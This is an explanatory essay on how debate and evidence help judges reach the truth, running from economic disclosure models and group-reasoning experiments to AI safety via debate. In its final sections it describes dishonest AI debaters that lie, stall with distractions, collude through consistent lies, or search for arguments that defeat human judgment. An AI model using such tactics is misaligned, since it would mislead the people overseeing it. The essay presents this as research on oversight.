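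In the tractor example, suppose nobody can prove the grade, but the rival can disprove any false claim about it. If the dealer claims a 4 and the tractor is a 2, the rival can produce a test that every 4 passes and this tractor failed. The buyer believes the dealer unless the rival refutes her, in which case the buyer pays only $10,000. A dealer with a 2 now does best by admitting it, because any higher claim would bring her $10,000 instead of $20,000. In practice, then, the rival may never have to speak. But the rule fails if there is even one exaggeration that he cannot refute, since the dealer will choose that one. It also fails if she can pay him to stay away.

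*Partial Provability in Communication Games*, an earlier working paper by Lipman and Seppi, gives trials, lobbying, political debates and contests for control of companies as examples of this kind of communication. Evidence in such settings is rarely impossible to fake, but faking it is often expensive. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models a legal process in which a fine depends on evidence, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. Suppose a careful factory can document its safety checks for $1,000, while a careless one would have to spend $50,000 forging the records. If the fine for missing records were $20,000, only the careful factory would produce them, but at $60,000 the careless one would forge them. Evidence that is good enough for a small dispute may therefore be useless in a large one. Sanchirico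 studies how to deter bad behaviour and argues that finding the truth has no direct role in that, so his model does not show how well such evidence would serve a judge who wants to know what happened.

### When the evidence may not exist

The buyer could draw a conclusion from the dealer's silence because he knew that she had a certificate. Suppose that only half of all dealers have one, and that he cannot tell which. A dealer who shows no certificate may now simply not have one. If the buyer reasons correctly, he will pay about $25,700 for a tractor offered without a certificate, and dealers whose certificates show a 1 or a 2 will hide them. A tractor worth $10,000 then sells for more than twice that. Honest dealers with no certificate get too little, since their tractors are worth $30,000 on average.

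An opponent helps only to the extent that he can get the evidence himself. If the rival dealer finds a copy of the certificate half the time, the naive buyer still overpays for half of the tractors graded 1 or 2. The same would happen in a trial over a product if the other side had no way to obtain the manufacturer's internal test results.

A judge can infer some of what is missing if she knows who was likely to have evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an adversarial procedure, in which the parties make their cases to an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates for himself. Shin assumed that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, and still found the adversarial procedure strictly better. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the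 evidence is inconclusive.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this works. A buyer claims that his tractor was already defective when he bought it, and the claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, he has an 80 per cent chance of being able to prove it. If it is false, the dealer has a 40 per cent chance of being able to prove that. In 10 per cent of all cases the claim is true and neither side produces proof, and in 30 per cent it is false and neither side does. When there is no proof, the arbitrator should therefore rule against the buyer, who was more likely than the dealer to have proof if he was right. She will then be wrong in 10 per cent of all cases. An arbitrator who instead investigates for himself, with a 60 per cent chance of finding the answer whether the claim is true or false, learns nothing when he fails. He has to guess in 40 per cent of cases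 and is wrong in 20 per cent of all cases.

In a working paper of the same title, Shin (1996) attributes the advantage to increasing returns from improving one party's information. In the example, raising the buyer's chance of having proof from 20 to 40 per cent would not reduce errors, because the dealer's silence would still be at least as informative as the buyer's. Raising it from 40 to 60 per cent would cut the error rate by ten percentage points, and raising it to 80 would cut it by another ten. If both parties had a 60 per cent chance of having proof, the two procedures would do equally well in this simplified case.

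Shin's arbitrator has to be quite sophisticated. If she put the burden of proof on the dealer, she would be wrong in 30 per cent of cases, more often than if she investigated alone. A judge who does not know what evidence each side could have presented therefore has trouble using the rule, and a party with a great deal of evidence benefits from seeming to have little.

Milgrom and Roberts also assumed that the sophisticated judge knows what the parties want. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, shows that revealing an advisor's motives can reduce how much the advisor discloses. In her model, a seller knows both how good an object is and how profitable the sale would be, and discloses information to steer the buyer towards the more profitable objects. Making profitability public removes the seller's reason to steer, so the seller may disclose less.

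### Who goes looking for the evidence

In all of these examples, the parties either have evidence or do not, but in practice somebody has to search for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why employing two partisans can be better than employing one neutral investigator, even if nobody starts with any information and everyone cares only about their pay.

Suppose a government can build a dam, protect the valley permanently, or leave things as they are. There may be strong evidence for the dam, against it, both, or neither. If there is both or neither, the right decision is to leave things as they are. The government hires an investigator but cannot see how hard he works, so it can base his pay only on its final decision. If it pays him when something changes, he will stop as soon as he finds evidence for the dam, because if he also found evidence against it, nothing would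 change and he would lose his pay. If it pays him when nothing changes, he has no reason to search, because finding no evidence also leaves things as they are.

With two advocates, the government can pay one advocate more for a decision closer to building the dam and the other more for a decision closer to protection. Each then gains by finding evidence for her own side, whatever the other has found. The dam's opponent works hardest to find the fact that the neutral investigator would have preferred to miss. The government still has to understand the evidence they bring, and each advocate will hide anything she finds that helps the other side. The arrangement therefore works best when each side can search for evidence independently.

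Partisans can also search for evidence in ways that favor their side. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, model senders who start with no private information and choose what to gather and communicate. A manufacturer might commission a six-month study of a disease that takes ten years to appear. Even if it published every result faithfully, the public would learn nothing unless someone else had the money and motive to run the longer study.

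### When there is time for only two arguments

Even two fully informed opponents may not have time to show everything. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies this limit in a model small enough to count every error. A judge must choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects of the situation each favour one outcome or the other, which gives 32 possible situations, and the correct outcome is the one that at least three aspects favour. Two debaters know the situation, and each wants to win regardless of it. They cannot lie, and they can raise only aspects that favour their own side. The judge would never err if a debater could show three aspects, but the debate has room for only two arguments in total.

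If one debater speaks and wins by showing any two favourable aspects out of five, the judge errs in the ten situations where the speaker has exactly two. A less obvious rule requires the speaker to show either two of aspects 1, 2 and 3 or both 4 and 5. Anyone with at least three favourable aspects can always do this, but someone with only two can do it in just four situations, which cuts the judge's errors from ten to four.

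| Rule | Errors in 32 situations |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks, and any two favourable aspects win | 10 |
| One debater speaks, and both aspects must come from the same group | 4 |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater gives an argument and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |
| One debater claims three aspects, and the other wins by disproving one | 0 |

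Adding an opponent helps when he can reply and the judge makes the value of his reply depend on the argument it answers. If both debaters speak at once, even the best rule makes more errors than the best rule for a single speaker, counting a fifty-fifty outcome as half an error. In Glazer and Rubinstein's rule for debates with replies, a debater who raises aspect 1 loses only if the other replies with aspect 2, and one who raises aspect 3 loses only if the other replies with aspect 4. Aspects 1 and 3 do not answer each other, even though all the aspects count equally.

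A debater's reply also shows which replies he could not make. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. The opponent has quoted an expert's report that his channel was better on Tuesday. The student has reports that the other channel was better on Wednesday and on Thursday, but has time to quote only one. About 69 per cent thought Wednesday was the better answer. If people expect a reply about the next day, skipping to Thursday looks like an admission that the opponent's channel was better on Wednesday.

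The judge in this model commits to a rule in advance, and the debaters know the rule and play it perfectly. If she instead decides after hearing the arguments, following the best rule can still be a stable pattern of behaviour, but so can following other rules, including a natural one that produces seven errors. Glazer and Rubinstein also doubt that people would use the best rule, because it can't be stated simply in ordinary language.

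In the last line of the table, debaters may also raise arguments they cannot prove. The first debater claims that three aspects support her, without proving any, and the second wins if he shows that one of these claims is false. He can't do this if all three are true, and if she has fewer than three, any list she gives contains a false claim. The judge examines only one aspect and never reaches the wrong verdict. Much as in Lipman and Seppi's work, the judge saves time by letting an opponent choose what to check. But the opponent has to know which claim is false, and the judge has to recognise the proof.

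Speakers also choose what to mention based on what they know about the audience. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model firms and political campaigns that learn about a person's tastes and then decide what to disclose. Both sides can benefit, because a shopper with little time may prefer to hear about the feature she cares about. The results depend on how much competition there is, whether people are wary of the selection, and whether firms can also tailor prices to each person.

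### Feature debates

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey extended the problem of limited time to debates between AI systems in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In their model, the world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of a picture, and the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know every feature each propose an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. A debater does better the closer the judge's final estimate is to her answer, compared with its distance from her opponent's. Debaters cannot lie about a feature, because Kovařík and Carey assume that the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it.

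The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly, except that she ignores why the debaters chose to reveal what they did. An expert who picked one study out of twenty to show her would mislead her. Still, if each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, the debate reaches the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. With N + 1 relevant features, the worst-case error is as large as possible.

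Kovařík and Carey describe three ways in which a short debate goes wrong. One is that some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a machine work, each part has an even chance of working, and in fact they all do. With five turns each, the honest debater can show that only five parts work, while the dishonest debater spends its turns on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the paint. The judge sees a 1 in 32 chance that the other five parts all work, so she sides with the debater who said no.

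Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of parts work, the judge's estimate stays at one half until she has seen every part. With different starting probabilities, she can become very confident after one turn and reverse herself after the next, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating it as a warning sign if the outcome depends heavily on the speaking order, because the debate is then probably not leading the judge toward the truth.

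The dishonest side can also stall by raising an alarming point that has a good but lengthy answer. For example, if it reveals that the machine was once under water, the honest side has to use its turns to show that a mechanic later replaced the motor, the wiring and the bearings. If each distraction takes one turn to raise and three to answer, the honest side runs out of time.

Debates go better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence. The judge can then multiply likelihood ratios, or equivalently add their logarithms, and each debater simply presents her strongest evidence first. After N turns each:

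log odds = prior log odds + N strongest items for − N strongest items against

The remaining error comes from evidence that neither side had time to present, and it can be large. Suppose the honest side has ten facts that each double the odds in its favour, the dishonest side has two that each divide them by eight, and the judge begins at even odds. If each side presents one fact per turn, the odds after two turns each are 4 to 64, and the judge gives the truth a probability of only 6 per cent. After ten turns each, the dishonest side has had nothing left to present since its second turn, the odds are 1,024 to 64, and the judge gives the truth 94 per cent. A case that rests on many modest facts therefore needs a longer debate than one that rests on two strong ones.

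If the importance of features falls off quickly enough, the judge can stop the debate early and lose little accuracy. Kovařík and Carey let debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time and assume that each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it. After sixteen rounds, the answer is within a sixteenth of the largest amount by which it could vary. But to use this result, the judge has to know beforehand which features matter most.

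### Debate as the removal of positions

In his 2013 book *Debate Dynamics*, the philosopher Gregor Betz models debate without a judge. A position labels every statement under discussion true or false, so three statements allow eight positions. An argument such as "p, therefore q" rules out the two of the eight in which p is true and q is false. As the debate continues, fewer positions remain tenable, and a debater whose position is ruled out has to move to another.

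Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build on this framework in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*. They place two debaters at random positions and make one position the truth. In the basic version, no argument may rule out the true position. When an argument rules out a debater's position, she moves to the tenable position that changes the fewest of her beliefs. She wants true beliefs but dislikes changing her mind, so her payoff is w × (number of true beliefs) − (number of changes), where w measures how much she cares about truth.

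The researchers compared sixteen ways of choosing premises and conclusions, along with refusing to debate. Bold strategies, which attack either the opponent's whole position or the debater's own, reached the truth most reliably. Attacking one's own position resembles Socrates' willingness to be refuted. When debaters care little about truth, both refuse to argue and end with half their beliefs correct, as they would by chance. When they care more, often one argues boldly while the other avoids disturbing her own beliefs and benefits from the first one's arguments. In a narrow range, caring more about truth makes the pair less accurate, because each debater more often chooses arguments that frustrate the other.

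The process view raises the question of where the truth enters this model. The statements are logically independent, so their meaning doesn't make "p, therefore q" a good argument. The argument counts as valid only because the true position happens to survive it. Every accepted argument therefore carries reliable information about the world that the debaters did not produce by arguing.

Handfield and colleagues also let the debaters accept some invalid arguments by mistake. These can rule out the true position, after which further argument can take both debaters further from the truth. In long debates, less argumentative strategies then do better than bold ones, because they sometimes reach a stalemate before the true position is ruled out. In the model, these mistakes happen at random with a fixed probability. An adversary would look for the invalid arguments that people are most likely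 to accept, and because the model has no judge, only the other debater could reject them.

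## Does the better-supported view win when people argue?

Models of debate depend on assumptions about how a judge responds to arguments. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how people actually respond, but mostly in experiments where nobody had searched for the most persuasive false argument.

### A theory of why people reason

People often reason badly on their own. They fail simple logic puzzles and look for evidence that supports what they already think. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber propose that this is because reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate other people's arguments, rather than for solitary thought.

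They consider a listener who wants to avoid being deceived without missing useful information. A speaker she has no reason to trust can start from premises she already accepts and show her that rejecting his conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. She can then check the argument instead of relying on his honesty, so both of them benefit from being able to reason.

Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people judge arguments better than they produce them. A speaker wants to convince, so he looks mainly for points that support his side, while a listener who might be misled should be harder to satisfy. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, they called the production of reasons "biased and lazy" and said that people are much more objective and demanding when they evaluate others' reasons.

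Some older experiments fit this prediction. When psychologists asked people to defend their views on questions such as why children fail at school, most did not anticipate objections. But when researchers asked mock jurors for a verdict and then showed them a different verdict, nearly all could argue against it. In another study, students heard either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam. Among those who would have to take the exam, the strong arguments were much more persuasive than the weak ones. Jurors have no such stake in a verdict, so they may weigh arguments less carefully.

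One commentator accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but says people later came to use it for reflective thinking and important decisions. Mercier and Sperber can accept most of this, because they claim only that argument is the main function of reasoning. Another critic says that some of the experiments test whether people can judge an argument's content, while others test whether they can follow its structure, and that doing well at one does not show they can do the other. For example, a juror might notice that a study had too few patients but miss that the expert's conclusion does not follow from it.

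### A puzzle that groups solve

The most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many people choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and the 4 can't break it whatever is on its back.

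About one person in ten solves this puzzle alone. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to groups of undergraduates in 1998, about 75 per cent of the groups solved it. Their study had only twenty groups, and later studies found smaller gains. In Maciejovsky and Budescu's *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), success rose from 9 per cent for individuals to 50 per cent for groups. Even so, when Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how individuals and groups would do on the task, in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, even specialists underestimated how much discussion helps.

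Mike Oaksford and colleagues suggested that the arguments might not be responsible, and that the others might follow whoever seems cleverest, or people might try harder in a group. Mercier and Sperber reply that, according to the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. General intelligence is also a poor guide to who has solved the puzzle, since its correlation with success is only 0.33. As for effort, offering people money, even a lot of it, does not generally improve their reasoning.

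In a further experiment, reported in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could show each other their answers but could not talk.

### Being right against being confident

A confident person might still win over a group whether or not she is right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this with other puzzles in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). In one, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that nobody can tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married,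 she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her.

The researchers gave this problem to 98 Swiss students, first alone and then in groups of three to five. They gave three arithmetic puzzles to 151 French ten-year-olds in the same way. The children had to work out how long four birds take to fly round a mountain if three birds take 30 minutes, and how many books are on a shelf if one book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. They also had to work out how much a collector gains if he buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90.

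| Puzzle | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups where a member who was right prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is married (adults) | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 |
| Birds (children) | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Books (children) | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamp (children) | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

In five of the eleven adult groups, a single student with the right answer convinced the others, who had all agreed on the wrong one. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had a wrong answer. The researchers counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it, which rules out lucky guesses.

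The bird puzzle shows how much a discussion depends on what the participants already know. The right answer prevailed in every group where someone had it. Of the 17 groups where nobody did, only one found it. But on the marriage problem, three of the eleven adult groups in which nobody had solved it beforehand worked out the answer together, using only the facts in the question.

An online experiment by the same researchers resembled a very short debate. Participants answered the marriage problem, then read one argument for the right answer and one for the usual wrong answer. Of the 55 people whose answers were analysed, 5 (9 per cent) were right before reading the arguments and 26 (47 per cent) were right afterwards. Reading both sides helped a great deal, but more than half still chose the wrong answer.

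To test whether the winning argument had merely sounded clever, the researchers changed the question to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person. Nobody could tell from the information given, so the same argument for "yes" was now invalid. It persuaded only one of the 26 people who had started with the right answer.

### Why these puzzles favour the truth

Psychologists call problems like these demonstrable, meaning that someone who cannot find the answer knows enough to recognise it when another person explains it, and the person who found it has the ability, motivation and time to explain. Debate can correct an error under much the same conditions. The puzzles also contain all the information needed to solve them, so nobody can win by hiding a fact.

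The right answer to the stamp puzzle can be hard to defend. The collector makes €10 on each of his two sales, so he gains €20. Many people answer €10, because they think he lost €10 by buying the stamp back for more than he had sold it for. Even children who had added up the payments correctly had trouble explaining what was wrong with this reasoning. In four groups, the children with the right answer were on average less confident than those with a wrong one, and only one of these groups got it right. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the supposed loss is hard to dismiss when the collector buys the same stamp twice. In an earlier study of undergraduates, the share giving the usual wrong answer fell from 46 to 12 per cent when the puzzle involved two different objects.

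Discussion can even spread a mistake. Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation. The children did worse after discussing it, probably because they lacked the concepts needed to recognise the right answer. Trouche and colleagues think the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments, as many mistaken physical theories have had.

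On questions of perception or general knowledge, researchers can reproduce the outcome of a group discussion by combining the members' separate answers and giving more weight to the confident ones. Weighting by confidence works well only if confident people tend to be right. If everyone already agrees, discussion can make them more extreme, because each member hears new reasons for the shared view and nobody has a motive to challenge those reasons. Reviews of research on political deliberation, where few answers can be proved correct, describe the results as mixed or inconclusive.

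The question about silicone implants falls in between. It has a right answer, and an epidemiologist could explain how to find it, but a juror may not know enough statistics to recognise a good explanation.

The people in most group experiments also all wanted to solve the puzzle. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps when people share incentives but disagree. Maciejovsky and Budescu found that shared incentives are not always necessary. They replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting interests, and people learned about as much as they did in ordinary groups. But the researchers attribute the improvement partly to feedback from the payoffs, and jurors usually get no feedback on whether their verdict was right.

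### Experiments with courtroom procedure

Experimenters have also compared the adversarial and inquisitorial procedures that Shin modelled. Defenders of the adversarial system claim that it stops a judge from deciding too early. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this claim in 1972 by having students judge whether a man accused of assault had acted lawfully. Some students first read about similar cases that led them to expect guilt. The students then heard evidence supplied by the experimenters, either from two opposed advocates or from one neutral presenter. The earlier cases influenced the students' verdicts less when two advocates presented the evidence.

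The experiment could not show which procedure uncovers better evidence, because nobody had to search for any. Also, the judges in the neutral version only listened, whereas a real inquisitorial judge asks questions and decides what to pursue.

The same researchers later studied how lawyers search for evidence, with law students playing lawyers who could buy facts about a case. Partisan lawyers who found that the early facts went against their client searched harder than neutral investigators did. As a result, the case looked more evenly balanced than the full set of facts justified. A judge who hears six facts from each side may not know that one lawyer had to search much longer to find them. This is a drawback of the zeal that Dewatripont and Tirole counted in favour of advocates.

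In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker and colleagues had participants play the parties to a dispute and the person deciding it, and varied who knew the decisive facts. The inquisitorial procedure was better at bringing out a damaging fact when only one party knew it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it. An opponent needs some idea of what to ask about. In real litigation, lawyers can demand documents before the trial, which may provide such clues. A brief laboratory dispute cannot reproduce that process or the skill of experienced lawyers.

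*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models the two systems as trading off the parties' better information against an investigator's neutrality, and finds that neither system is always better.

In Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins's study of jurors and competing experts, participants answered mathematics problems after hearing from two people who knew the answers and had opposed interests in what the participants chose. Competition alone did not bring the weaker participants up to the level of the stronger ones. Penalizing lies or threatening to check the experts' statements did, and letting the experts exchange reasons had a similar effect. These measures did much less to close the gap in performance between easy and hard problems. The experimenters could punish any lie because they knew the right answer to every problem, but a court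 can rarely punish an expert for a misleading opinion about a disputed disease.

All these experiments also start with a dispute that somebody has to decide. Outside the laboratory, the procedure affects which disputes reach a judge, because people who expect a costly fight may settle first.

### From human argument to AI debate

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, draws an optimistic conclusion about AI debate from Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for winning arguments. The theory would explain many of reasoning's faults, such as overconfidence, yet people can still use reasoning to understand complicated scientific subjects. Ngo infers that debate between AI systems might also lead towards the truth, even if their training does not reward exactly the right behaviour. He adds that, to prevent a catastrophe, debate would only have to be reliable enough to detect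 one coming, not to settle every subtle question.

A critic replied that reasoning could not have evolved only for winning arguments. A new kind of argument cannot win until listeners find it convincing, so the first people who found it convincing must have benefited in some other way. If arguments were good only for persuasion, we would have no reason to expect them to help anyone build a spaceship. Ngo agreed and said he meant a contest in which speakers tried to persuade while listeners tried to tell better arguments from worse ones. His optimism therefore depends on how well listeners can tell the difference.

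The critic also argued that human listeners evolved to cope with human persuaders, so a system that searches much harder for sentences people will approve of should eventually find some that defeat their judgment. Ngo accepts that human judgment will fail at some point. He hopes debate will first let people evaluate more complex arguments than they can now, and that this will be enough to help them work out how to make AI systems safe.

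The experiments on human groups give only limited support to this hope. Group members were usually students or schoolchildren of about the same ability. Those defending a wrong answer believed it, had not practised defending it, and were not using arguments selected from many failed attempts. The invalid argument in the marriage problem persuaded one person in 26. If an adversary could keep trying new invalid arguments on the same person, each with an independent one-in-26 chance of success, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of persuading that person within sixty attempts. In a debate, the honest side could search just as hard for replies, but none of these experiments tested whether that would be enough.

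The listeners were also nearly able to solve the problems themselves. In the Swiss experiment, 39 per cent of the students later solved two new puzzles of the same kind on their own, compared with the 22 per cent who had solved the first one alone. Many had learned the method as well as the answer. A person judging two far more capable AI systems may have to decide without ever understanding the subject that well.

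Ngo doubts that argument alone is enough. In what he calls a very rough summary of history, people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, then made rapid progress once they also began to test predictions. When he wrote this, experiments on AI debate did not yet let debaters make checkable predictions, and he thought that adding them could make debate much more powerful.

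## How could a weak judge decide a question by watching two stronger debaters?

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of a system's answers or actions they prefer. This can work even when people cannot do the task themselves. A person cannot show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but she can see whether it did one. The method stops working when people cannot tell good work from bad, and Irving and colleagues proposed debate for such tasks. A person may be unable to produce a long scientific argument or see what is wrong with it, but she might recognise a flaw if another system pointed it out. If she cannot judge that objection either, a reply to it might help, and then a reply to that reply. A debate continues this exchange until it reaches something she can judge.

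### A contest between two copies

In the basic game, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but they could then collude by telling lies that fit together.

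"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate should end when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge feels sure. Alice cannot win by switching to Hawaii, because Bob's answer has already beaten hers. The judge therefore hears a single line of argument rather than a list of everything that matters about every destination.

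The debaters would learn through self-play, in which a system plays against a copy of itself and training reinforces the moves that win. Programs have become very strong at Go and chess this way, because every improvement also gives the system a tougher opponent. Self-play also keeps the two debaters equally skilled. If one were much stronger, it could tell lies that the other could not refute.

Training the debaters takes more debates than people have time to judge, so another model would learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said this step worried him, but he hoped that checking whether one statement follows from another would be easier than reasoning at length. If the judge model instead has to reach human level before it can train the debaters,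 developers must first find a safe way to train it.

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as the proposal assumes, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and enough training might lead it to do so. But self-play isn't guaranteed to settle on the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then start losing to a copy that has gone back to lying.

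### Following a dispute to one checkable step

In the interview, Irving described a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The two debaters knew computer science, while the judge had some background but did not know the field. A debater who gives a false definition loses at once, because the opponent can point the judge to an encyclopaedia. One who claims that quantum computers can solve all these problems has to say how. If she invents a method, her opponent can press her on its details until they disagree about a piece of algebra, which the judge can check by hand or with software.

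Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the debaters can narrow the dispute by repeating the same step. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves) there are in some range. The judge has time to test one number but not all of them, so Alice has to split her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks that half, and Alice has to split that half's count in the same way.

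Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The debate might go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
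| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

After six rounds, Alice has to claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 17, and decides for Bob. The judge has checked six additions and one number. A debate over about a million numbers would take 20 rounds, and one over about a billion would take 30.

If Alice had given the right total and counts, she would have been correct at whichever number Bob's path reached. Her victory would then be evidence for the whole count, even though the judge had checked only one number. But if Bob has to guess which half contains the mistake, Alice may win with a false total.

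### What the proof establishes

Computer scientists classify problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They call a procedure efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an efficient procedure can check. For example, finding out whether a large number has a factor below a trillion may be very hard, but anyone given such a factor can confirm it by division. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. It includes every question in NP and, most researchers believe, many others, such as which player can force a win at Go when the rules limit the number of moves.

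An efficient judge with one adviser can settle questions in NP, because the adviser finds the proof and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues showed that an efficient judge with two debaters can settle any question in PSPACE. The proof uses formulas in which "there exists" alternates with "for all". Here is a short one, in which x, y and z can each be true or false:

There exists an x such that, for all y, there exists a z such that (x or y) is true and z is the opposite of y.

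Alice chooses x and z and tries to make the last part true, while Bob chooses y and tries to make it false. Alice starts by making x true, so "x or y" is true whatever Bob does. Bob then chooses y, and Alice gives z the opposite value. She can always win this way, which is what it means for the formula to be true. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could copy her choice and win. So the formula that begins "there exist an x and a z such that, for all y" is false.

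The judge only has to check whether the last part holds for the three chosen values. A formula with 100 letters has about 10³⁰ combinations of values, but one game has only 100 moves. The proof is completed by an established theorem that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula of this kind whose length stays within a fixed power of the question's length.

The holiday question has the same form with only two moves. Alice claims that there exists a destination, Alaska, such that for all alternatives Bob could name, the judge would not prefer the alternative. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, Alice has to open with the best one, because Bob could beat any other answer by naming a better place.

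The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Perfect play matters even in the small example, because Alice will lose if she carelessly starts by making x false, even though the formula is true. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that debate solves fewer problems than the theorem suggests if one drops optimal play and counts only the problems that an efficient human can actually verify. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Still, it shows that a judge with limited time can, in principle, decide questions whose answers she could not check alone.

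The formula also contains everything needed to decide whether it is true, so the debaters need only compute. They could not settle a question about an unseen coin this way. Randomness is a problem even in a pure calculation. If each step of a simulation has only one possible result, two debaters can narrow a dispute about it by repeatedly halving it, as they do with a prime count. But if each step involves some randomness, a dishonest debater can choose a plausible outcome every time and still reach a final result that almost never happens, and the judge would find no single step that was wrong. Irving and colleagues left open how debate should deal with this.

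Human judges also make errors that the theorem leaves out. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A debate follows only one line of argument, so it may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing people less prone to this bias, or training judges, but they leave open whether people judge well enough.

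### An experiment with hidden digits

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program they had trained to name a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. Two debating programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge, which could see nothing else.

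In the main version, the liar had to name a digit before play began. In another version, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could switch the digit it argued for during the game.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side's win rate when the liar could change its story | Honest side's win rate when the liar named a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
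| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to name a digit first, the programs played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest program was credited with a win only if it won all nine. It still did far better than when the liar could change its answer, because a debater who has committed to a claim leaves the opponent much less to refute.

Irving and colleagues attribute the honest debater's success to the picture, which probably contains more pixels that support the truth than pixels that support a lie. In one game, the picture showed a 5, and the liar argued for a 6 by revealing the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest debater responded by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels.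 An honest debater therefore could not point to a dark gap where an 8 would have a line.

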